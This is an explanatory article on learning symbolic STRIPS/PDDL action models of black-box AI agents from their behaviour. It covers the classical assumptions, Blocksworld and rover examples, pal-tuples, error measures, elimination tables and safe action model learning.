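# Learning symbolic models of AI agents from their behaviour: deterministic, fully observable and unchanging agents

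## What a symbolic model of an agent is, and what the classical setting assumes

A symbolic model of an AI agent is an explicit description of the agent's actions. For each action, it lists what must be true before the agent can act and what becomes true or false afterwards, in human-readable terms such as at(rover, place). The format comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Planning researchers began writing these descriptions by hand around 1970 for their programs to use. Since about 2021, a smaller group of researchers has studied how an outsider can work out such a description for an agent whose internals are hidden (a "black box"), by watching it act or testing it in a simulator.

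### Why a user would want one

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) starts with a user who wants a grocery-delivery robot to fetch some shopping but does not know whether it can do the job. The user could ask a human courier whether they would pick up orders from several people and whether they think it is all right to carry refrigerated food in a regular bag. If the courier answered "yes" to both in summer, the user would have cause for concern. The user cannot question the robot this way. Its software may be unavailable or hard to understand, and it probably has no description of its own preconditions in words the user knows. But it can carry out instructions in a simulator, and an assessor can build a model from the results.

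With that model, the user can work out whether the robot can do a task, under what circumstances it can't, and what else will have changed by the time the task is done. The AI safety literature calls these other changes side effects. In the AAAI 2025 tutorial *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, Srivastava and Verma describe them as cases in which an agent achieves its objective "but with unexpected problems". A list of effects is a natural place to look for them, since it covers every change an action makes that the vocabulary can express, wanted or unwanted.

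The tutorial explains why conventional software verification does not suit "taskable" systems, meaning those that take their tasks from the user. Verification needs the program, a model of its environment and a safety property. For a car's controller, the property might be that the velocity stays between 0 and 20, or that it is zero when the car reaches the terminus. The designer normally supplies most of this, but the user of a taskable system chooses the task, and the code may have adapted in ways that the designer never saw. The user has no program to inspect and very likely no formal property to check it against.

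The STRIPS format, named after the program that introduced it, suits this reader because it can be translated almost mechanically into plain sentences of the form "in situations where X holds, if the agent does A, Y will result". It can also be used to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the battery had been less charged.

### States and actions, with a rover as the example

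*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) uses the example of a battery-powered rover with limited storage, based on a benchmark from the International Planning Competition. The rover's action for collecting a rock sample is enough to introduce all the definitions.

A predicate is a named property or relation with slots for objects. The predicate (at ?r ?w) has one slot for a rover and one for a waypoint, and the question marks indicate variables. Filling the slots with particular objects, as in (at rover1 waypoint1), gives a statement that is true or false. A state assigns a truth value to every such statement.

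To avoid listing every false statement, planners adopt the closed-world assumption, under which any statement missing from the list of true ones is false. It is the default in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which became the field's common notation after Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) published its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition. Even the reverse of a listed statement is false unless it is listed too. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) gives an example in which the list contains (accessible car Paris Berlin) but not the reverse, so the car can drive from Paris to Berlin but not back.

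In PDDL the rover's action, in its original form, looks like this:

```
(:action sample_rock
  :parameters (?r ?s ?w)
  :precondition (and (equipped_rock_analysis ?r)
                     (battery_half ?r)
                     (at ?r ?w))
  :effect (and (rock_sample_taken ?r)
               (store_full ?r ?s)
               (not (battery_half ?r))
               (battery_reserve ?r)))
```

The three parameters stand for a rover, a store and a waypoint. The precondition holds in a state if the rover has its rock-analysis equipment, has a half-charged battery and is at the waypoint. The effect of executing the action is that the rover has taken a sample, its store is full, and its battery has dropped from half to reserve.

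Nayyar and colleagues write a model as a pair M = ⟨P, A⟩, where P is the set of predicates and A the set of actions. Each action a has a header (its name and parameters), a precondition pre(a) and an effect eff(a), and both of these are conjunctions of literals, that is, of predicates or their negations. An action is applicable in a state s when s satisfies pre(a). The result of executing it is a new state a(s) in which every literal of eff(a) holds and every other statement keeps the value it had in s. Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, in *A review of learning planning action models*, express the same rule as an operation on lists of true statements:

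s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Here del(a) contains the statements that the action makes false, and add(a) those it makes true.

Suppose the true statements are (equipped_rock_analysis rover1), (battery_half rover1) and (at rover1 waypoint1). All three preconditions of sample_rock(rover1, storage1, waypoint1) are true, so the action is applicable. Applying it deletes (battery_half rover1) and adds the three positive effects, which leaves five true statements: the rover still has its equipment and is still at waypoint1, it has taken a sample, its store is full and its battery is on reserve. The rover cannot sample again, because (battery_half rover1) is no longer among the true statements and is therefore false.

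The precondition does not mention the store, so according to the model, a rover whose store is already full can sample again once it is recharged to half. Either the real rover can do this, which a mission planner would like to know, or the model is wrong. Nayyar and colleagues explain the predicate battery_half as *at least* half of the battery's capacity, so a fully charged rover also satisfies it. Someone who took the name to mean exactly half would wrongly predict that a full battery prevents sampling, so readers need the predicate's definition as well as its name.

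The rule that everything else keeps its value goes back to the start of the format, in *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which describes a problem solver for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. An earlier system, which treated planning as theorem proving, needed a separate axiom for each relation that an action left unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. The need for such axioms is called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes instead named only the relations that an action affects and assumed that the rest stay the same. Each of their "operators" had a name, a precondition formula, an add list and a delete list. PDDL keeps the convention but replaces the delete list with (not ...) entries among the effects.

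The convention keeps action descriptions short, but it can mislead anyone who uses the model to judge an agent. Leaving a predicate out of an action's effects means predicting that the action does not change it. If a learned model lacks a real effect, the user gets a confident wrong answer when "don't know" would have been safer. A learner therefore has to decide whether and how each predicate appears in each action's precondition and in its effect. Nayyar and colleagues call each combination of predicate, action and location (precondition or effect) a pal-tuple.

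### Functionality and capability

The action sample_rock is an instruction that the rover accepts. Whether the rover can bring back samples from three waypoints on a limited supply of power depends both on the instructions it accepts and on how well its planner combines them.

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) distinguishes an agent's functionality, which is its set of primitive actions, from its capabilities, which are what it can bring about through its own planning or learned policy. The paper uses a small computer game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player's character, Link, must defeat the monster Ganon, take a key and leave through a door. The agent's primitive actions are keystrokes, while one of its capabilities might be defeating Ganon when Link stands in the next cell. A complete description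 of the keystrokes would be accurate but nearly useless to someone who wants to know whether this agent can beat Ganon, because keystrokes are too fine-grained and show only the choices open to the agent, not what it manages to do with them.

A capability has preconditions and effects just as an action does, so the same notation serves for both. But as Verma and colleagues point out, a change to the agent's algorithms can alter its capabilities without changing its actions. A model of functionality gives an upper limit on what the agent can achieve. If no sequence of actions leads to a goal, no planner will get the agent there, but even if such a sequence exists, this agent may never find it.

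### From repairing one's own model to judging someone else's

STRIPS controlled Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes through connected rooms, using operators that people had to write by hand. This gets harder as domains grow. *ARMS (2005)*, a paper on learning action models from observed plans, describes building a model from scratch as exceedingly difficult and time-consuming even for domain experts. Arora and colleagues add that an expert with limited knowledge of the real domain can write errors into the model, and the planner then depends on those errors.

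By the 1990s researchers were letting planners correct their own descriptions of actions. Carbonell and Gil (1990), in *Learning by Experimentation*, gave the planner PRODIGY a method for adding preconditions and effects when observations differed from its predictions, and for generating experiments when several explanations fitted. Gil (1994), in a later paper with the same main title, tested the approach in a system called EXPO.

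Suppose EXPO has an operator for opening doors that lacks the precondition that the door is unlocked. The operator works as long as the doors happen to be unlocked, but does nothing at the first locked one. EXPO then looks up which predicates held in all its earlier successes, treats each as a possible missing precondition, and experiments to find out which one matters. Missing effects are harder to detect. If the operator for putting an object down lacks the effect that the robot no longer holds it, the plan continues without trouble. EXPO notices the error only when it next has a reason to check whether the robot is holding the object, and by then any operator executed since the last check could be at fault.

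Gil removed up to half of the preconditions from a robot domain with 14 rules and trained EXPO on practice problems. In one of these damaged versions, EXPO could solve every test problem after training on 40 problems, although it had not recovered all the missing knowledge.

That result is good enough for a planner, which needs only the conditions that come up in its own tasks. Gil describes a case where a missing effect did no harm, because the action achieved a second goal that the planner had not predicted and saved it a step. The result is less adequate for someone who has to decide whether to trust the agent. That person most needs to know the unusual preconditions and side effects, and Gil remarks that people who write operators often forget these.

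Most later work on learning from recordings still produced models for planners to use; Arora and colleagues say that the learned model would ideally be fed back into the planner. The purpose changes explicitly in *Asking the Right Questions*, where Verma and colleagues separate the learner from the agent. Their assessment module belongs to the user's side, works in the user's vocabulary and chooses its own tests with a questioning algorithm, AIA. They connect this to *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, in which Srivastava asks how humans would work with AI systems and proposes principles for such systems. One class of systems in that proposal makes it easy for operators to learn safe use, and an assessment module is one way to bring an existing agent into that class.

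Under the new purpose, errors have different consequences. A planner that relies on a wrong model can learn from the failure of its plan, but a user who relies on one approves a task that should not have gone ahead, and may learn of the mistake from an accident. Assessing an agent for a user may also need the support of the agent's manufacturer, whereas a planner can repair its own operators without anyone's cooperation. *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2024 doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, calls for assessments that are readable, correct and applicable to many types of agent. It also calls for them to require little of the agent, because manufacturers might otherwise refuse to support them.

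### What the classical setting assumes

For the simplest version of the problem, Srivastava and Verma list five assumptions: the user's vocabulary matches the simulator's, the black-box agent provides a list of its capabilities, the agent's model is stationary, the environment is deterministic, and the setting is fully observable. The methods depend just as heavily on two unlisted assumptions, that preconditions are plain conjunctions and that the simulator behaves as the world will. Researchers do not claim that real agents meet all of these conditions. Verma and colleagues present determinism and full observability as a starting point for a problem that had not been solved even under those two assumptions.

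The user supplies a shared vocabulary of predicates, each with a function that computes its truth value from a simulator state. The learner can then translate any simulator state into statements the user understands and see which of them an action has changed. The translation is only as accurate as these functions. In a blocks-world example from Verma and colleagues, on(a, b) is true when a has the same horizontal position as b and a greater height. They concede that such vocabularies can be inaccurate. This definition, for instance, counts the top block in a stack of three as being on the bottom one.

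The learner is given **a list of the agent's actions or capabilities**. The agent's maker has to publish its instruction set anyway, or nobody could use the agent. The learner can conclude that its model is complete once the model describes every entry on the list. In the tutorial's list, "capabilities" covers any named behaviours the agent announces, including primitive actions. The learner will never test anything the agent can do that is not on the list.

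The classical setting assumes a **stationary agent**, whose true model stays the same during observation, during testing and afterwards, when the user relies on the result. A learner can then treat a recording from last month and a test from this morning as evidence about the same model. Nayyar and colleagues note that most earlier work assumed this, although sensors and actuators fail, agents adapt to their surroundings, and users put them to new purposes. In the second half of the tutorial, Srivastava and Verma replace "stationary" with "adaptive" and keep the other four assumptions.

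**Deterministic outcomes** mean that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a learner needs to see that result only once. In the tutorial, opening a door breaks this rule. It succeeds with 95 per cent probability; otherwise the player loses the key and the game ends. An observer who watched ten independent attempts would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing them all succeed. In that case, a learner that assumed determinism would leave the possibility of failure out of its model.

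**Full observability** means that the learner knows the truth value of every predicate in every state it sees. Together with determinism, this lets it trace any difference in outcome to a visible difference in the starting state. If the rover's battery level were hidden, the learner couldn't do this, because sampling would succeed on some days and fail on others from states that look identical. The same problem arises if the battery level is visible but the user's vocabulary has no predicate for it, so full observability depends partly on the vocabulary.

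**Preconditions are conjunctive**, meaning that every condition on the list must hold. If an action succeeds once in a state where a predicate is false, the learner can therefore permanently rule out that predicate as a positive precondition. *Asking the Right Questions* explicitly assumes that the agent's model can be expressed with conjunctive preconditions, add lists and delete lists. If the rover could sample with a half-charged battery *or* while connected to a lander, one success at the lander without that charge would lead the learner to drop the battery requirement, and the model would then be wrong everywhere else. PDDL itself is less restrictive. The manual by Ghallab and colleagues allows "or" in preconditions and effects that occur only under some condition, as two separate optional features. In one of its examples, anyone can try to put an object into a briefcase at any time,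 but nothing happens unless the two are in the same place, so the action cannot be described with only preconditions and unconditional effects.

**A faithful simulator.** Verma and colleagues reasonably defend the assumption that simulators are available. Developers of game-playing agents, autonomous cars and factory robots already test in them, and access to a simulator lets an outsider assess an agent while the maker keeps its internal software private. The simulator must also be faithful for a learner's conclusions to hold in the kitchen or on the planet where the agent will work. The tutorial names the gap between computed behaviour and real outcome as one source of problems for users, but does not list fidelity among its assumptions. Asking the agent more questions will not reveal that a simulator is unfaithful, because every answer comes from that same simulator. Someone has to compare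 the model's predictions with recordings from the field.

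## Setting up an assessment: vocabulary, simulator and measures of error

An assessor needs four things before learning can start: the user's predicates with their functions, the names and parameters of the agent's actions, a simulator that the assessor can put into a chosen state, and a set of starting states. Verma and colleagues generate the starting states at random beforehand. If one of these inputs contains a mistake, a learning algorithm usually still returns a model, but the model is wrong in a way that depends on the mistake.

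Blocksworld, the standard toy problem in planning, is small enough to trace such mistakes step by step. A robot arm moves blocks between a table and the tops of other blocks, using the actions pickup, putdown, stack and unstack. Five predicates describe the state: on(x, y), ontable(x), holding(x), handempty, and clear(x), which means that another block can be put on x. *A Comprehensive Framework for Learning Declarative Action Models* (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2022) defines stack(x, y), which puts x on top of y. Its preconditions are holding(x) and clear(y). Afterwards on(x, y), clear(x) and handempty are true, and holding(x) and clear(y) are false.

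### When the inputs are wrong

Suppose the user leaves clear out of the vocabulary. The arm is holding b1, and b2 is on the table. Stacking b1 on b2 succeeds if nothing is on b2 and fails if b3 is on it. The fact on(b3, b2) is true only in the second state, but the precondition of stack(b1, b2) can't mention b3 because b3 is not one of the action's parameters. Everything the precondition can mention is the same in both states, so the deterministic agent appears to behave inconsistently. A learner given both outcomes will find that no candidate model fits. A learner given only successful actions won't encounter the contradiction, and its model will wrongly allow the arm to stack a block on one that is already covered.

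A predicate can also be in the vocabulary but evaluated incorrectly, which is a real danger when its function is an image classifier. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, point out that learners that work by elimination discard the true formula after a single noisy observation. If the function once returns false for holding(b1) while the arm is stacking b1, such a learner permanently drops that precondition.

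Unnecessary predicates do less harm if the assessor can run tests. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, describe a delivery robot that has only encountered blue crates. A learner that only watches the robot might conclude that a crate has to be blue, but an assessor can check this with a single test using a red crate.

In the second input, action names are easier to supply than parameters. Verma and Srivastava assume that the user knows the names, and otherwise have the agent list them first. Parameters are harder because an action can affect objects that are not among them. Jewett and colleagues describe a robot whose action wipe(sponge, plate) knocks a soda can off the plate if one is standing there. The can is not a parameter, so a plain STRIPS model cannot record what happens to it, and a user reading the list of effects would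 miss the kind of side effect that the list is supposed to reveal. Still, *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) reports correct models from recordings that gave, on average, half of each action's arguments, as long as the recordings were long enough and contained enough objects.

The simulator has to let the assessor choose the starting state, which makes each test an experiment. Verma and Srivastava treat this choice as an intervention, as in causal inference. A "hard" intervention changes only one variable, while a "soft" one changes others too. In Blocksworld, an assessor who makes holding(b1) true must also make handempty false, so no legal test can show whether stack requires a non-empty hand *in addition to* the held block. If the simulator can't be put into a chosen state, the assessor has to steer the agent there with actions whose effects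 are still unknown. Jewett and colleagues' learner, which they also ran on a real robot arm, searches four actions ahead for situations in which the remaining candidates' predictions differ.

An assessment also needs a supply of states, and assigning truth values at random is a poor way to generate them. With three blocks there are 19 statements, giving 2¹⁹ = 524,288 assignments, of which only 22 describe a possible arrangement of the blocks. In *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, Stern, Lamanna and colleagues mention the "unnatural" state in which two blocks are each on top of the other, and argue that a model's errors in such states may not matter.

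Starting from a legal state and letting the agent act is safer, but the agent's behaviour then affects which states are sampled. In Barman, a benchmark about mixing drinks, a robot can refill a used shot glass in one step or clean it first and then fill it. An optimal planner always refills in one step. Stern and colleagues therefore mix optimal and non-optimal plans and insert a random action with 20 per cent probability. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) uses random walks of 2,000 steps and aims to give every action an equal share of the test states. If an action is not applicable in any sampled state, the assessor will not see its effects in the sample.

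### Pal-tuples, modes and the number of candidates

A model should hold for all blocks, not only b1 and b2, so the learner fills a predicate's slots with the action's parameters instead of particular objects. Each way of filling them is a lifted instantiation of the predicate. In an example from Verma and colleagues, the action load_truck(?v1, ?v2, ?v3) has three parameters and the predicate at has two slots, which gives nine instantiations. Types reduce this number. In the rover domain of Nayyar and colleagues, the predicate can_traverse has one slot for a rover and two for waypoints, and the action navigate has one rover and two waypoints as parameters, so only four instantiations match the types. For stack(x, y), the predicates have 11 instantiations in total: four for on, two each for clear, holding and ontable, and one for handempty, which has no slots.

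The predicate in a pal-tuple is one of these lifted instantiations, and the pal-tuple's mode is positive, negative or absent. For the action stack, clear(y) is positive in the precondition and negative in the effect, and ontable(y) is absent from both. A complete model assigns one mode to every pal-tuple, so learning a model means determining those modes.

Each pair of a lifted predicate and an action has two pal-tuples with three modes each, which gives nine combinations. Nayyar and colleagues exclude two of them, positive in both places and negative in both, since an effect that repeats a precondition changes nothing. That leaves seven values per pair. With two actions and five propositions there are ten pairs, and the number of possible models is

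7^(2×5) = 282,475,249 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁸

Gripper, a benchmark in which a robot carries balls between two rooms, has 20 pal-tuples by Nayyar and colleagues' count, and so has exactly the number of models given above. Their version of Rovers has 402 pal-tuples, or 201 pairs, which allows about 10¹⁷⁰ models. That is too many to test one at a time, but the number of pal-tuples is manageable, and a learner can determine their modes a few at a time.

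One extra single-slot predicate in the user's vocabulary gives stack two more pairs and multiplies its number of candidate descriptions by 49. Restricting the form of the model reduces the number. Aineto and colleagues use an encoding without negative preconditions, in which an action can delete only statements that it requires. Each pair then has four possible values instead of seven, so stack has 4¹¹ candidate descriptions (about 4.2 million) instead of about 2 billion. This reduction is useful only if the agent obeys the restriction. Three of the 20 benchmark domains that Stern and colleagues list contain actions that delete statements they don't require.

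### Comparing two models on paper

The simplest measure of error is the number of pal-tuples whose modes differ between the learned model and the true one. Nayyar and colleagues use it to measure both how accurate a learned model is and how much an agent has changed.

Expressed as a percentage, this measure makes poor models look better than they are. Blocksworld has 52 pal-tuples by their count, and 25 of those are absent in the standard version. A blank model, with no preconditions or effects, is therefore 48 per cent accurate.

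Precision and recall avoid this by ignoring the entries that both models leave blank. Precision is the share of the learned entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the true entries that the learner found. In an example from Stern and colleagues, unloading a package requires the truck to be at the location and the package to be in the truck. The learned model has the first condition but replaces the second with a requirement that the package be at the location, so precision and recall for the preconditions are both one half.

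Low scores on paper need not mean bad predictions. Suppose a learner finds the correct model of stack(x, y) but adds three preconditions: handempty, clear(x) and ontable(x) must all be false. Three pal-tuples are now wrong, and precision for the preconditions falls to two in five. Yet whenever the arm is holding x, its hand is not empty, and x is neither clear nor on the table. The extra conditions hold every time the real ones do, so the two models give the same prediction in every legal state. (If the maker fitted a second arm, one hand could be empty while the other held x, and the condition on handempty would begin to matter.)

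Verma and colleagues call two models functionally equivalent if every query, consisting of a starting state and a plan, gets the same answer from both. Their algorithm may return several such models because no query can rule any of them out. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) uses the term more loosely, for two models that can solve the same set of problems for any set of objects, even with different plans. Its tool removes redundant actions from both models and then searches for a mapping between their predicates. It confirmed equivalence for every domain examined in under 43 seconds, but it can be inconclusive when several actions share the same effects.

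The looser definition suits reformulating a domain to make planning faster, but it is too loose for judging an agent. For example, adding a command that combines two existing ones does not change which problems can be solved, yet a user would want to know that the command exists.

All these comparisons require a written copy of the true model. Researchers have one because they take a known benchmark and hide its model from the learner. Someone assessing a real black-box agent has no such copy, so they have to compare the learned model's predictions with the agent's behaviour.

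### Comparing predictions and plans

Stern and colleagues define two measures of prediction, both computed on test states in a simulator. Predicted applicability asks whether the model allows an action in the states where the agent can execute it. For each action,

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP counts the states in which the action is possible both in the model and in reality, FP those in which only the model allows it, and FN those in which it is possible only in reality. Predicted effects applies the same formulas to the statements that change when the action is executed.

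Two further measures come from giving the learned model to a planner. The solving ratio is the share of test problems for which the planner finds a plan that works. The false-plan ratio is the share for which it finds a plan that can't be executed or doesn't reach the goal.

The plan measures are needed because one wrong pal-tuple can ruin a model. If we delete a single entry from the correct Blocksworld model, the effect of stack that makes handempty true, the model is still right on 51 of its 52 pal-tuples. Aineto and colleagues give a six-step plan for turning over a tower with b1 on b2 on b3: unstack b1, put it down, unstack b2, stack it on b1, pick up b3, stack it on b2. In the damaged model, the hand is neither empty nor holding anything after the fourth step, so it can't pick up b3, and no later action can free it. A planner with this model finds no plan for any goal that takes two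 stackings, which rules out most towers.

Stern and colleagues' own experiments contain even starker cases. The researchers gave four learning algorithms ten recordings in each of 20 domains. The table compares two of the algorithms, SAM and OffLAM, in three of the domains. SAM is designed never to produce a false plan.

| Domain and algorithm | Preconditions on paper (precision / recall) | Predicted applicability (precision / recall) | Solving ratio | False-plan ratio |
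|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldminer, OffLAM | 0.80 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Goldminer, SAM | 0.39 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Childsnack, OffLAM | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Childsnack, SAM | 0.63 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP, OffLAM | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP, SAM | 0.29 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each domain had at most ten test problems, so intermediate ratios would be imprecise, but the ratios here are all 0 or 1. In Goldminer, OffLAM's model is closer to the true model than SAM's when the two are compared as written, and it predicts perfectly on the test states, with scores of 1.00 for effects as well. Yet every plan made with it fails, because it lacks one negative effect that never appeared in the recordings. SAM handled the same gap by adding a precondition, which counts as an error in the written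 comparison but kept its plans valid.

A model can predict perfectly in the test and still plan badly because the test states came from an agent that planned with the correct model. Stern and colleagues warn that a planner using a flawed model can choose plans that pass through states where the model is wrong, if the error makes the goal look easier to reach. Goldminer looks like a case of this.

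Other recent work has also moved away from comparing text. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) rejects textual difference as a measure of usefulness and instead measures applicability and problems solved. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) keeps an action-by-action error score but adds a test of whether plans carry over between the original and reconstructed domains.

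Conventions for scoring actions that a learned model never allows are not yet settled, and they can change a result completely. In the documentation for AMLGym, the software released with Stern and colleagues' benchmark, *Predictive power* assigns a precision of 1 and a recall of 0 to such an action. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* sets precision to 0 when a learned domain allows nothing at all. In line with the first convention, an older learner called OLAM scored 100 per cent precision and 0 per cent recall for applicability on two of six domains in Jewett and colleagues' experiments, so precision without recall is close to meaningless here.

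*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) used the F1-score, which combines precision and recall into one number, to compare a cautious model with a permissive one and found that neither was better overall. But the F1-score gives wrongly allowing an action the same weight as wrongly forbidding it. For a user, the first error may cause an accident, whereas the second leaves a capable agent idle.

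Side effects need a separate measure, because the plan measures count a plan as a success if it runs and reaches the goal, whatever else it changes. Jewett and colleagues report a model of Miconic, a benchmark about lifts, that underestimated how many passengers would board but still solved its tasks, since visiting a floor twice carried no penalty. Recall for predicted effects would expose such an error, because it falls when an action changes something the model predicts will stay the same. However, it covers only states in which the model allows the action. SAM's model of TPP scored 1.00 despite missing some effects, because the actions concerned had preconditions that no state could satisfy. An assessor can reduce this problem by planning with the learned model, running those plans in the simulator and scoring every transition, including the one at which a plan fails.

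## Learning a model from complete recordings of behaviour

A model is easiest to learn from a log of the agent's past work that records every state and every action. Each step in the log is a transition, which consists of the state before the action, the action itself and the state after it. A sequence of transitions is a trace. Researchers call learning passive when the learner cannot choose which traces it gets. With complete traces, the basic method is to start with all possible models and eliminate every one that a transition contradicts.

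### Crossing out values

For each pair of a lifted predicate and an action there are seven possible combinations of precondition mode and effect mode. In the notation of Nayyar and colleagues, ⟨+, −⟩ means a positive precondition and a negative effect, and ∅ means that the predicate is absent from that place. A transition shows whether the predicate was true before the action and whether it was true afterwards. Their elimination table lists which of the seven values can produce each observation:

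| ⟨precondition, effect⟩ | true → true | true → false | false → true | false → false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨+, −⟩ | | yes | | |
| ⟨+, ∅⟩ | yes | | | |
| ⟨−, +⟩ | | | yes | |
| ⟨−, ∅⟩ | | | | yes |
| ⟨∅, +⟩ | yes | | yes | |
| ⟨∅, −⟩ | | yes | | yes |
| ⟨∅, ∅⟩ | yes | | | yes |

The rows follow from what the modes mean. If the predicate is a positive precondition, it must have been true before the action ran, which leaves only the first two columns. A negative precondition leaves only the last two. A positive effect means that the predicate ends up true, a negative effect that it ends up false, and an absent effect that it keeps its value. So ⟨+, ∅⟩ fits one column, because the predicate has to start true and stay true. ⟨∅, +⟩ fits two, because the predicate has to end up true but can start with either value.

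Every row with a precondition has one "yes", and every row without one has two. Whenever a value with a precondition survives, a value with the same effect and no precondition also survives. Successful transitions can therefore show that a predicate is *not* a precondition, but they can't show that it is one, however many we observe.

Take the Blocksworld action stack(x, y), and suppose the user's vocabulary has one extra predicate, red(x). The action then has 13 pairs and 7¹³ candidate descriptions, about 97 billion. The log contains four uses of the action:

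1. The arm puts b1, which is red, on b2, which is also red and stands on the table.
2. The arm puts b1 on b3, which is not red and stands on the table.
3. The arm puts b1 on b3 again, but this time b3 is on top of b2.
4. The arm puts b2 on b1, which stands on the table.

| Predicates | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holding(x), clear(y) | ⟨+, −⟩ ⟨∅, −⟩ | same | same | same |
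| on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | ⟨−, +⟩ ⟨∅, +⟩ | same | same | same |
| red(y) | ⟨+, ∅⟩ ⟨∅, +⟩ ⟨∅, ∅⟩ | ⟨∅, ∅⟩ | same | same |
| ontable(y) | ⟨+, ∅⟩ ⟨∅, +⟩ ⟨∅, ∅⟩ | same | ⟨∅, ∅⟩ | same |
| red(x) | ⟨+, ∅⟩ ⟨∅, +⟩ ⟨∅, ∅⟩ | same | same | same |
| ontable(x), holding(y), on(y, x), on(x, x), on(y, y) | ⟨−, ∅⟩ ⟨∅, −⟩ ⟨∅, ∅⟩ | same | same | same |
| Candidate descriptions left | 209,952 | 69,984 | 23,328 | 23,328 |

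Five predicates change in the first transition, which determines the effect on each of them. In the second transition, red(y) is false before and after. Only ⟨∅, ∅⟩ fits both this and the first transition, so the colour of the lower block is irrelevant. The third transition leaves ⟨∅, ∅⟩ as the only value for ontable(y) in the same way. The fourth adds no information, because every predicate takes a value that already appears for it in the log.

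In the log, the arm never stacks a block that isn't red. The block may have to be red, its being red may be irrelevant, or the arm may paint each block red as it puts it down (⟨∅, +⟩). One transition with a non-red x would settle which of these is true, but it would still leave 7,776 candidates. More logs wouldn't reduce that number, because in any legal state where the arm can stack x on y, the other unsettled predicates have the same values as in the existing log.

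Some combinations of observations rule out every value. For example, the table has no row for a predicate that goes from true to false in one transition and from false to true in another. A light switch behaves like this, and describing one requires conditional effects. Every value is also ruled out if a predicate starts true in two transitions but ends true in only one. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, an empty set of candidates indicates that either the observations are noisy or the true model is not of the assumed form.

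### Safe action model learning

A planner needs only one of the 23,328 candidate models. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) choose the most cautious one. Their method is meant for agents that must avoid failed actions, such as a team of nano-robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body, which probably couldn't make a new plan if the first one went wrong. Such an agent also can't experiment, so it has to learn entirely from traces of plans that worked.

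Their rules treat a state s as the set of all literals that hold in it, including negated ones. For an action a, with s ranging over the recorded states before it and s′ over those after it:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

The first rule implies that a literal can be a precondition only if it held before every recorded use of the action. The second implies that a literal must be an effect if it became true during some use, and can be an effect only if it held after every use. The cautious model takes the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects. To build it, the learner starts with every literal as a precondition and no effects. It then goes through the transitions, deleting preconditions that were false before the action and adding literals that became true to the effects.

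From the Blocksworld log, this gives stack its five real effects and eleven preconditions. The two real preconditions are that the arm holds x and that y is clear. Eight more are negative conditions that always hold when those two do, such as the arm not being empty, and the last is that x must be red.

Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if, whenever it allows an action, the agent can execute that action and ends up in exactly the state the model predicts. The proof that the learned model is safe has two parts. First, its preconditions include all the true ones, so the agent can execute any action the model allows. Second, every learned effect is real, because it occurs in the log. The model can miss a real effect only if the literal was already true before every recorded use of the action. That literal is then a learned precondition, so the model allows the action only where the missing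 effect would change nothing. If the arm does paint blocks red, the model omits this effect but lets the arm stack only blocks that are already red. Since the model correctly predicts the state after the first action, the same argument applies to the second, and so on to the end of the plan.

The proof depends on deterministic outcomes, full observability and an unchanging model. The claim that the log would have shown a missing effect if it could make a difference requires deterministic outcomes, so it fails for the door that occasionally makes the player lose the key. Deleting preconditions requires full observability, because one wrong reading can make the learner delete a real precondition. The learner can combine all traces into one list only because the model is fixed. Suppose an update makes the rover need a full battery for sampling, where half used to be enough. A single old success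 at half charge makes the learner delete "battery full" as a precondition, and the resulting plans fail. More old traces can't fix this, because the learner never restores a deleted precondition.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, expect that a weaker guarantee, safety with high probability, is achievable if noise is random and its rate is known. If outcomes are also random and the noise differs between predicates at unknown rates, they argue that learning a safe model seems impossible even in principle, because the learner can't distinguish a real condition with a noisy sensor from a mere correlate.

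### How many traces are enough

A safe model can still be useless. With no traces at all it allows no actions, and every plan it yields works because there are none. Stern and Juba therefore also prove a bound on how often the model fails to find a plan for a task that the agent can do. It is enough to have

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

traces. |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values that a variable can take (two for a predicate that is true or false). ε is the share of future solvable tasks for which the model may yield no plan. δ is the probability that the traces are so unrepresentative that the model misses more tasks than that.

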